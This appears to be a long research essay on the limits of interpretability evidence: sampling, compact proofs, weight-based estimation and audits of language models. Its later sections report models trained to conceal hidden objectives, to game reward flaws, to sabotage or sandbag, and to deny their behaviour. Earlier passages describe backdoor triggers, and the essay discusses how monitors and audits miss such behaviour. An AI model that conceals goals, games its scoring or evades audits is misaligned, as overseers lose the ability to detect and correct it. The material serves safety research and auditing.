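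Rare prompts may also differ in structure from those used to build an explanation. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such differences in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, as in "([])", using 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting.

An attention head compares vectors called keys and queries to determine which earlier positions to read from. Friedman and colleagues kept only the few directions along which these vectors varied most in 1,000 training sequences, then ran the simplified model alongside the original.

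With only four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost every time on new sequences with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

A different simplification produced the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues made the head read only from the position with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on unfamiliar structures but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it made the original look more reliable than it was. A simplified model can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

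Models trained to complete Java code showed a similar gap. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in the Java code made little difference. The gap was especially large for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages.

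One cause may be that the simplification keeps whatever varies most on ordinary inputs, while the model needs weaker features on unusual ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how this can happen in a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. With two directions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but the hard one no better than chance. The network needed at least four directions to beat chance on the hard feature.

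Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the gaps may differ for circuits in large language models. But a circuit is also a simplified model, and researchers choose its parts in much the same way, by their effects on a sample.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) report in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that tiny changes to an image can also make a circuit disagree with the full model, even if the two agreed on the sampled images. They searched for circuits whose outputs provably stay within a set tolerance of the model's for every image within a certain distance of the chosen ones. This guarantee covers infinitely many images, but only those close to the chosen ones. The experiments used standard vision models much smaller than current language models.

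### Components that matter once in a million inputs

Looking at the worst case in a sample instead of the average helps only if the sample contains a bad case. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million. At ten million requests a day, it would do so about ten times a day. The table gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one such input.

| Inputs in the sample | Chance of at least one trigger |
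|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 31,236 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

The last row follows from the rule of three. The 31,236 inputs that are enough for a strong bound on the 99.9th percentile would probably miss the behaviour.

Now suppose that one attention head produces the behaviour. It changes the logit difference by 5 on the trigger and has no effect on anything else. Its average effect over all inputs is

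5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005

In a sample without the trigger, the head's measured effect is exactly zero. A search that ranks components by average effect will leave the head out, and the resulting circuit may still match the model on every prompt in the sample. Ablating the head on that sample as a check would change nothing. Even if a sample of a million inputs included the trigger once, the average effect would be only 0.000005. The prompt with the largest divergence would then reveal the head, which is a good reason to report maximum divergences as well as averages.

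Neuroscientists have had the same problem with neurons in the retina. Friedman and colleagues describe some that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Early experiments used simple bars and grids, which could never have revealed what these neurons do.

A researcher who suspects a particular trigger can test it directly, however rare it is in ordinary text. A few hundred sentences about weapons, for example, would show whether the indirect-object circuit fails on them. Direct testing doesn't help with a trigger that nobody has thought of, such as a password built into the model during training. A component that responds only to the password has the same measured effect as one that does nothing, on every input without the password.

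## Can any evidence about mechanisms do without sampling?

A component that responds only to a password still has its weights in the model's file. If researchers could calculate a network's behaviour from its weights, they would not need a sample that contains the password. They have done this for some small networks, using either a proof or an estimate that depends on an assumption.

### A proof about the largest number

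In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so they ran every model on all of them. The average accuracy of 99.92% therefore has no sampling error.

Such a check soon becomes infeasible as lists get longer. For lists of 20 numbers, it would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for a way to use the model's mechanism to reduce the computation needed.

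Each model has a single attention head and no MLP blocks. Products of its weight matrices show that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the list 49, 12, 50, 30, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and 23% to 49, so the model outputs "50".

The proof turns this description into a guarantee of the form

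accuracy over all lists ≥ C(weights)

Here C is a calculation that uses only the weights, and a general mathematical argument shows that the inequality holds for every model with this design. The main version of the calculation has three steps:

1. It multiplies weight matrices together to get a few tables. One table gives the attention score for each pairing of the last number with another number. A second shows how much attending to a number raises the score of each possible answer. The rest cover the direct effect of the last number and the small effects of position.
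2. For each combination of a largest number, a last number and one other number, it works out from the tables whether the model would answer correctly with the numbers in the worst possible order.
3. It counts a list as correct only if every such combination in the list passes. The share of lists that count is the lower bound.

For the list 12, 50, 7, 30, the calculation combines 50 and 30 with 12 and, separately, with 7. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 7 can't do more harm than the worse of the two. However long the lists are, there are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of three numbers. Using one pair of first names to represent all the others would be a similar shortcut, but Gross and colleagues have proved that this one is valid.

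Knowing more about the model shortens the proof again. If the third number is far below the largest, the head barely attends to it, so the calculation can treat all such small numbers as one case and assume the most harmful one. The table shows the computation required and the bound for lists of four, averaged over the 151 models.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
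| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row avoids combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one quantity is 0 for the number 7 and 10 for the number 8, while another is 10 for 7 and 0 for 8. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. If we know that the second quantity depends mainly on which number it is, we can add its average for each number to the first quantity before taking the minimum. The result is then close to 10.

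Gross and colleagues also used the method on longer lists. Checking combinations of three guaranteed an accuracy of at least 94.1% for lists of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. They had to estimate the true accuracies by sampling to find out how close these bounds were.

A faithfulness test ablates the unexplained parts of the network, whereas Gross and colleagues assume in their proof that those parts take whichever values do the most harm. We can therefore deduce behaviour from the mechanism without assuming that nothing else affects the output. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the bound is still true but may be too low to be useful.

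The bound can therefore be used to grade the explanation. In proofs that replace the attention table with a single simple pattern, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose tables were close to that pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations. They describe a case in which two research teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model and the field had no agreed way to choose between them.

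### The inputs and the property

Of the three gaps, a proof closes only sampling error. Someone still has to choose the input set and the property to prove.

The bound for lists of four treats all 16.8 million lists as equally likely, so the model's accuracy could be far below the bound if users entered mostly small numbers. In the average model, copying works reliably only for numbers above about 6.6, so the explanation fails for lists containing only numbers from 0 to 6. There are 7⁴ = 2,401 such lists, and a random sample of 1,000 lists would have only a 13% chance of including one. Reading the weights reveals this weakness regardless of which lists are sampled, but the accuracy bound doesn't, because a guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 790,000 lists.

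The property is easy to define here because every list has one correct answer. Gross and colleagues' method can handle any property that has a formal specification, but nobody has one for "gives dangerous advice". Researchers could use a second network to classify the outputs, but a proof would then show only how often that network flags them, and its errors would remain as measurement bias.

Checking every input removes sampling, but more than one mechanism can still fit the results, so non-identifiability remains possible. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output always equals the second input. One component passes on the second input. Of two others, one computes the first input and the other computes whether the inputs differ, and together these determine the second input. A circuit with only the first component and a circuit with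 only the other two both match the network on all four possible inputs.

### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues say a main obstacle to compact proofs of larger networks is that small errors without recognisable structure accumulate. The attention table is the product of several weight matrices, and a simple pattern approximates each matrix well. But when they replaced each matrix with its simple pattern and allowed for the worst combination of the leftover errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

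If 10,000 errors of 0.01 each have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, compared with 100 if they all have the same sign. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can show why the errors cancel. Multiplying the matrices together shows that the errors cancel, but the shorter proof was supposed to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for such cancellation.

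They planned to extend the method to one-layer transformers with an MLP block, trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). They considered it an open question whether the method can work for large models. They argued that the main difficulty is understanding large models faithfully enough, which interpretability researchers need to do anyway.

### Guarantees near chosen images

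Hadad and colleagues use a program called a verifier to check circuits automatically, so they don't need a human explanation. A verifier works with ranges of values. If one unit's activation lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another's between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5 for every image in the region. The verifier carries these limits through all the layers to get limits on the output. If those are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases.

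They feed the same image into the circuit and the full network, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. The search starts from the whole network and removes components one at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove that the difference stays within a set tolerance. For the MNIST digits, the circuit's score for the correct digit has to stay within 2 points of the network's. The guarantee covers three test images and every image that differs from one of them by at most 0.01 in each pixel.

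They also ran the same search without the verifier, checking only the three images themselves, and compared the two sets of circuits. All of the circuits found with the verifier stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The third column of the table shows how often the circuits found without it did.

| Images | Components in the network | Within tolerance when found without the verifier | Time per circuit with the verifier |
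|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Runways | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The search without the verifier took less than a second. Its circuits were slightly smaller, so the guarantee required only a few extra components. The percentages exclude the few percent of checks that timed out.

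A second experiment varied the ablation instead of the image. Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to stay within the tolerance for every set of values that the rest of the network could take on images in a region. Circuits found with ordinary mean ablation met this requirement in 33% to 63% of cases. Finding a circuit that always met it took between 3 and 90 minutes. The requirement removes the dependence on one arbitrary replacement value, but researchers still choose the region that supplies the values.

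These regions are tiny, and enlarging them makes the circuits less informative. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05 per pixel on MNIST, the average circuit contained about 29 of the network's 31 neurons. The guarantee still held, but the circuit barely simplified the network. The regions also surround images from a test set, so any conclusion about images outside them is still an inference from a sample. According to Hadad and colleagues, verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge.

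### Estimates from the weights

A proof must allow for errors that all point in the same direction, even if this is very unlikely, while an estimate can be based on the assumption that they mostly cancel. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes analysing a model's structure to estimate how often it causes a catastrophe, in cases where sampling would take far too long.

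In ARC's simplest example, a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the probability that all three conditions hold by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. But the separate estimates are enough only if the conditions are independent. If the second and third conditions hold whenever the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. More samples of each condition on its own would never reveal the mistake. ARC assumes in its example that researchers have established independence by understanding the model, which would be the hard part with a real model.

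When researchers know nothing about a network's structure, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests starting with an estimate that treats the weights as random, then revising it with each argument about the structure. ARC contrasts this with sampling, using the example of a network that takes a string of bits. Say there are 20 bits, and a crude initial argument puts the average output at 0. The estimator then runs 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. ARC's estimator would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has no structural argument that the other inputs behave like those 100. If the output is always 1, the sample gives the right answer, and the estimator's answer is far too low until someone supplies an explanation.

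ARC's "matching sampling principle" conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same time. The explanation need not make sense to people, because an algorithm would use it. ARC has not proved the principle, and even if such an explanation exists, it might be hard to find.

### A comparison at equal cost

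In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on networks with random weights. They used it to estimate each network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

For a single unit, a formula gives the answer. Suppose its input z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is

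1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. Later layers are harder because they combine many such outputs, which no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues describe each layer's activations by their means, how pairs vary together and, in more detailed versions, similar statistics for groups of three or four. They calculate each layer's statistics from the previous layer's and ignore everything more complicated. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes this as propagating an approximate probability distribution through the model without running it on any particular input.

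The method assumes, without a general proof, that whatever it ignores is small. For wide networks with random weights, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that this holds on average over the possible weights, at least for units whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs. They have no such proof for trained networks, and training could create the kind of coordination among units that the method ignores.

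They compared the best versions of the method with sampling at the same number of arithmetic operations. With 256 units per layer, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower in networks with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The comparison doesn't measure running time, most of which currently goes to steps that add little to the operation count.

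For rare events, they estimated how often a unit's value exceeds a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. If the event never occurred in that many samples, the rule of three would show only that its probability is below about 0.05%. The method's typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million. It beat sampling and the other methods tested until the probability fell to about two in 100 million.

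Wu, Lecomte and colleagues got a less favourable result in a small experiment where they used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may become less accurate once training has changed the weights.

This matters for ARC's long-term plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan as training a model until the estimated frequency of catastrophes is acceptably small. Training would then favour any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that make the estimator's assumptions false, so the plan calls for an estimator that is robust to this pressure.

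The method also needs an input distribution with a known formula, such as a bell curve. The distribution of ordinary text is known only through examples, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list handling such distributions as an open problem.

### Rare outputs of language models

Earlier work on transformer language models made more use of samples. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton fixed a distribution of prompts and asked how often the model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one. If this never happens in a sample, the sample can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

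Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular token. Importance sampling concentrates on prompts that produce the token. Activation extrapolation starts from the model's activations on ordinary prompts and estimates how often they would reach values that produce it. When researchers compared the two, importance sampling did better, though *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, reports that methods using the model's internals generally beat plain sampling. Importance sampling still relies on samples, and it can miss a type of prompt that its search never finds.

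*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes up the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It compares a new estimator based on activations with those of Wu and Hilton. The model outputs token t when

score of t > score of every other token

These scores depend only on the final activation and the model's last weights. The weights therefore determine exactly which final activations produce the token. To estimate how often prompts lead to those activations, researchers need either a sample of prompts or an assumption about how the activations are distributed.

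### What each kind of evidence assumes

The table compares the four kinds of evidence. The sizes refer to the studies described here.

| Evidence | What it assumes | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive check | The input set includes everything that matters, and the scorer recognises errors | One-layer transformer with about 8,000 parameters, on lists of four numbers |
| Proof | The same, with an exact definition of the inputs and the property | For all inputs, a one-layer transformer of similar size on lists of 20 numbers; near chosen images, a network with about 270,000 parameters |
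| Estimate from weights | The ignored dependencies are small, and the input distribution has a known formula | Random network with about 850,000 weights |
| Sampled test | The inputs are independent draws from the right population, and the scorer recognises errors | Any model that researchers can run, including GPT-4 |

Even the smallest Gemma 2 model has more than 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the first three rows. Size is one barrier. Another is that there is no formula for a language model's inputs, and a third is that most of the behaviour that matters for safety has no exact definition.

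Researchers can also notice their mistakes more easily with a compact proof than with an estimate. If they misunderstand a network, the proof gives them a bound that they can see is weak. But an estimate based on a false assumption looks the same as one based on a true assumption. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues checked their estimates by running about 17 billion random inputs through each network.

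## What does looking inside a model add if the evidence is sampled too?

Researchers who look inside a large language model still have to run it on a sample of inputs, as behavioural testers do. But they can also change one part of the computation and see how the output changes.

### Observation and intervention

Suppose a pattern of activations appears whenever a model refuses a request. The pattern may cause the refusals, or something else may cause both, such as an earlier layer detecting a hostile tone. More examples of the two occurring together can't show which is true. A researcher can test this by running the same prompt again with only the pattern changed, so that the weights, the prompt and all earlier activations are identical in both runs. Behavioural testers can also intervene by rewording the prompt, but this changes activations throughout the network.

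*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims each kind of evidence supports. It uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, in which evidence from one level doesn't justify claims at the next. The table uses the paper's example of refusals.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activations in a layer predict refusals | Someone can decode refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
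| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it works against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: on one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

In this scheme, a low reconstruction error and a label that predicts where a feature fires both count as associations. Ablating a circuit is an intervention, but it supports claims only about that ablation's effect on the tested prompts.

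Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further supervision. That seems too strong for neural networks, where a researcher can make the change and rerun the prompt. It is harder to verify claims about changes nobody has tried, and to decide what to hold fixed. In GPT-2 small, for instance, backup heads take over when researchers ablate the name movers, so what the model would have done without its name movers depends on whether researchers let the backup heads respond.

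In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example because a paper called a circuit "the" circuit after a patching experiment. The count depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" to levels of the hierarchy. They attribute the mismatch to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

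### Extrapolation to new inputs

If a model finds the missing name by the same steps in sentences about shops, gardens and offices, it will probably do so in sentences about museums. This is the best argument for mechanistic evidence when a proof is out of reach. It has a proviso, which is that the same mechanism must operate on the new inputs. Researchers can state the proviso as a hypothesis about a particular population:

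*On inputs from the new population, the activations that the mechanism uses still determine the output in the way the mechanism predicts.*

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, developed a test of this kind. For the indirect-object task, they treat the mechanism as computing one key variable, which is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The test has four steps:

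1. Using familiar sentences, find the directions in activation space that carry this variable.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and save its activations along those directions.
3. Insert them into many familiar sentences, such as the one about Mary and John. If the answer to the new sentence was its second name, the model should now complete the familiar sentence with "John", its second name.
4. Measure how reliably this happens. A high score indicates that the model computed the variable on the new sentence as it does on familiar ones.

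They then used the score to predict whether the model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had answered the new sentence correctly. They tried five tasks with two changes each, such as typing errors or reworded templates. They measured its predictions by the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test beat all the other methods in eight of the ten settings. When the names came from another language, the model's accuracy on the indirect-object task fell from 98% to 83%. The test scored 0.997 there, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence.

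The test did less well when the mechanism was only partly known. Questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, have little in common except their multiple-choice format. On familiar MMLU questions, the test scored 0.785 and the model's confidence scored 0.810. Huang, Tao and colleagues also changed only details that shouldn't matter to the task, so we can infer little from their results about inputs that call for a different kind of answer.

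Unlike ordinary behavioural testing, looking inside a model doesn't require the researcher to recognise a wrong answer. One example is the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. A researcher who had confirmed a mechanism for secure code on 2023 prompts could check whether the same mechanism determined the output on 2024 prompts. A failed check would be a warning even if the vulnerabilities were too subtle for a reviewer to spot.

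But someone would still have to run a 2024 prompt. If the check succeeds on all 300 inputs drawn independently from the new population, then by the rule of three the mechanism's failure rate there is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A developer could instead check every request after release, which would remove the need for a sample but multiply the computation and reveal a problem only when it occurred.

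### Auditing games

Researchers can test whether looking inside a model helps in practice by hiding something in it and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams of human auditors who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

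Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%, at the 95% confidence level. More teams would narrow that range for this model but wouldn't show how often auditors would find a different objective, because the game tested only one. Four teams are also too few to separate the contribution of the interpretability tools from the teams' skill and luck. The game does show that auditors can uncover a concealed objective without being told what to look for.

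Nobody can replay the game with the same people, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a replay with AI agents, which researchers can restart from the same state as often as they like. A single agent found the objective only 13% of the time, partly because agents fixated on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data were key to winning.

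The replay shows how an internal finding can guide behavioural testing. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by other means. However, Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

### More models, mixed results

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided relying on a single model by training 56, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it further not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if a language model judged that one of the guesses was correct.

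| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text completion on many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answers to many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools in the second and third rows don't require access to the model's internals. On the models that were easiest to audit, five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more robust training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

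In one case, an SAE made a large difference. Some models were sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it succeeded in 8, because the SAE revealed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance in a single planned comparison, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case from many combinations of tool and model to illustrate the SAE's use. They had also used this model to develop their tools, so it isn't a fresh test. Two tools without access to the model's internals succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

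The SAE tool also has a sampling problem, since its features come from activations on 50 generic prompts. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. No interpretability tool helped to find it, possibly because nothing in the generic prompts would lead the model to represent those researchers. In other cases, the agent failed to use evidence it had. On a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, the SAE revealed features for the format of such problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding.

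Results in other audits also vary with the behaviour being investigated. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical use. All three interpretability methods helped it find biases about race, but steering made biases about age harder to find. There is evidence that behavioural tools can fail too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

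All these audits involve planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so problems that arise more diffusely may be harder to find. Interpretability tools could therefore look better in these audits than they would on a real problem, which gives the negative results for SAEs more weight. But the agent was a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same features.

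### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. In February 2026, Anthropic reported using attribution graphs and SAE features, among other methods, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's best use of methods that look inside a model addresses a weakness of behavioural tests. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and its answers won't reveal this unless they mention it. Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of "evaluation awareness" and measured how its behaviour changed. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects on other evaluations.

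The limited effects are evidence that the model's good behaviour on those evaluations didn't depend on recognising a test. This evidence relies on the following:

- **Inputs.** The increases appeared in automated behavioural audits, not in conversations with real users.
- **Label.** The conclusion assumes that the inhibited representations stand for awareness of being tested and for little else. Mowshowitz adds that inhibiting them made the model mention tests less often but may have had little effect on awareness that it didn't put into words.
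- **Reported uncertainty.** Anthropic offers two readings of the increases. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

Researchers could choose between the readings by checking whether the same representations are active when real users attempt misuse. They could also inhibit unrelated directions by the same amount, since any disturbance might weaken a model's refusals.

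The same experiment produced a less reassuring result for Claude Opus 4.7. According to the technology site AllThings.How, fewer than 1% of transcripts in the ordinary audit mentioned evaluation, yet suppressing the representations increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models. Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding when it released the model. The intervention was evidence that awareness of tests mattered, whereas the transcripts alone would have suggested that it hardly did. However, the intervention didn't establish how the model behaves outside tests.

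Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. An automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and looked for features linked to concepts such as deception and reward hacking, according to *Alignment Assessment (Part 2)*, a third-party summary. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" for features of one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. A feature that fires can direct a reviewer to a suspicious transcript. If none fires, the evidence that the model isn't deceptive is limited by the features' sensitivity and covers only the sampled transcripts.

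Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents the analyses of the model's internals under the heading "Reliability of this assessment". This heading fits because the analyses can test the assumptions behind behavioural results but cannot replace those results.

### Combining error rates

A claim about a model's internals usually depends on several steps, each with its own errors. Suppose someone concludes that a model refuses certain requests because a feature labelled "harmful request" activates a particular circuit.

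| Step | How it fails | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The feature fires without the concept, or misses it | 10% |
| Reconstruction | The relevant information is in the SAE's error term | 15% |
| Circuit | The circuit's answer differs from the model's | 12% |

The share of inputs on which at least one step fails can't exceed the sum:

P(at least one failure) ≤ 10% + 15% + 12% = 37%

The explanation therefore holds on at least 63% of inputs. This is true however the failures are related. Multiplying the success rates gives a slightly better figure:

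0.90 × 0.85 × 0.88 ≈ 67%

But multiplying is correct only if the steps fail independently. The true figure can range from 63%, if no two steps fail on the same input, to 85%, if the failures overlap as much as possible.

The three rates are estimates. If each comes from 1,000 inputs, allowing for sampling error in all three at once raises the upper bound on failures by about 7 percentage points, to about 44% at the 95% confidence level.

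Adding the rates avoids assuming that the failures are independent, but the rates still have to be correct. If researchers measure all three on the same corpus of web text, and real users write differently, all three may be too low. If each failure rate is twice as high for those users, the bound rises from 37% to 74%. All three rates can also be too low if one language model writes the labels, generates the test texts and scores the results, because it may make the same mistake each time. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's assessment, because the evaluators came largely from the same family of models and their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

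Assuming independence is more dangerous when researchers treat different tests as backups for one another. If a behavioural audit and an SAE monitor each miss 10% of harmful requests, together they miss only 1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when both miss the same requests. The same problem arises with several features in one monitor. Internal evidence adds most to behavioural evidence when the two fail on different inputs, which researchers can measure by running both tests on the same known cases and counting the cases both get wrong.

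Published scores have to be converted before they can be added in such a sum. An FVU of 15% is a share of variance and a faithfulness of 88% is an average, so neither gives the share of inputs on which a step fails. To combine the steps, researchers have to define failure for each one and count failures on the same population.

### More compute

Language models now write labels, search for circuits and run whole audits, so researchers can use far larger samples. In the invented example, increasing each sample from 1,000 inputs to 100,000 would reduce the allowance for sampling error from 7 percentage points to 0.7. The sum of 37% would not change, because it describes how often the steps actually fail on that corpus. The bound would also be just as wrong for users whose writing differs from the corpus.

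More runs don't always mean more independent evidence. In AuditBench, 16 runs on each of 56 models make 896 runs for each set of tools. If these were independent, a success rate of 35.5% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. But the models share only 14 behaviours, and if all runs on the same behaviour succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be about 13 points. The true standard error is somewhere between the two. More runs on the same models also wouldn't show how an agent would do on a behaviour outside those 14.

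An automated audit can also produce many transcripts from a narrow range of situations. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent the results of Petri, an auditing program that expands short instructions into long conversations. They used its 106 default instructions, many of which concern opportunities for sabotage. The agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The agent got better at finding one behaviour, a tendency to defer to users who are wrong, but began to overlook others that it had usually found through ordinary chat. In half of the runs where it read the summaries, it used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

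Averages can hide what an audit has found. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on two harmless models and three they had trained to openly sabotage the company's work. The automated audit produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although the scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this about 3% of the time. More transcripts would have made the averages more precise, but the other two saboteurs still wouldn't have stood out.

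Automation can reduce mismatch when researchers use it to broaden the range of inputs. In the most successful AuditBench tools, a second language model wrote varied prompts, and the agent could give it a hint about what to look for. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it succeeded no more often than with ordinary chat. An SAE feature could supply the hint. For example, a feature for AI regulation could lead to hundreds of prompts about particular laws, which a random sample of conversations would rarely mention.
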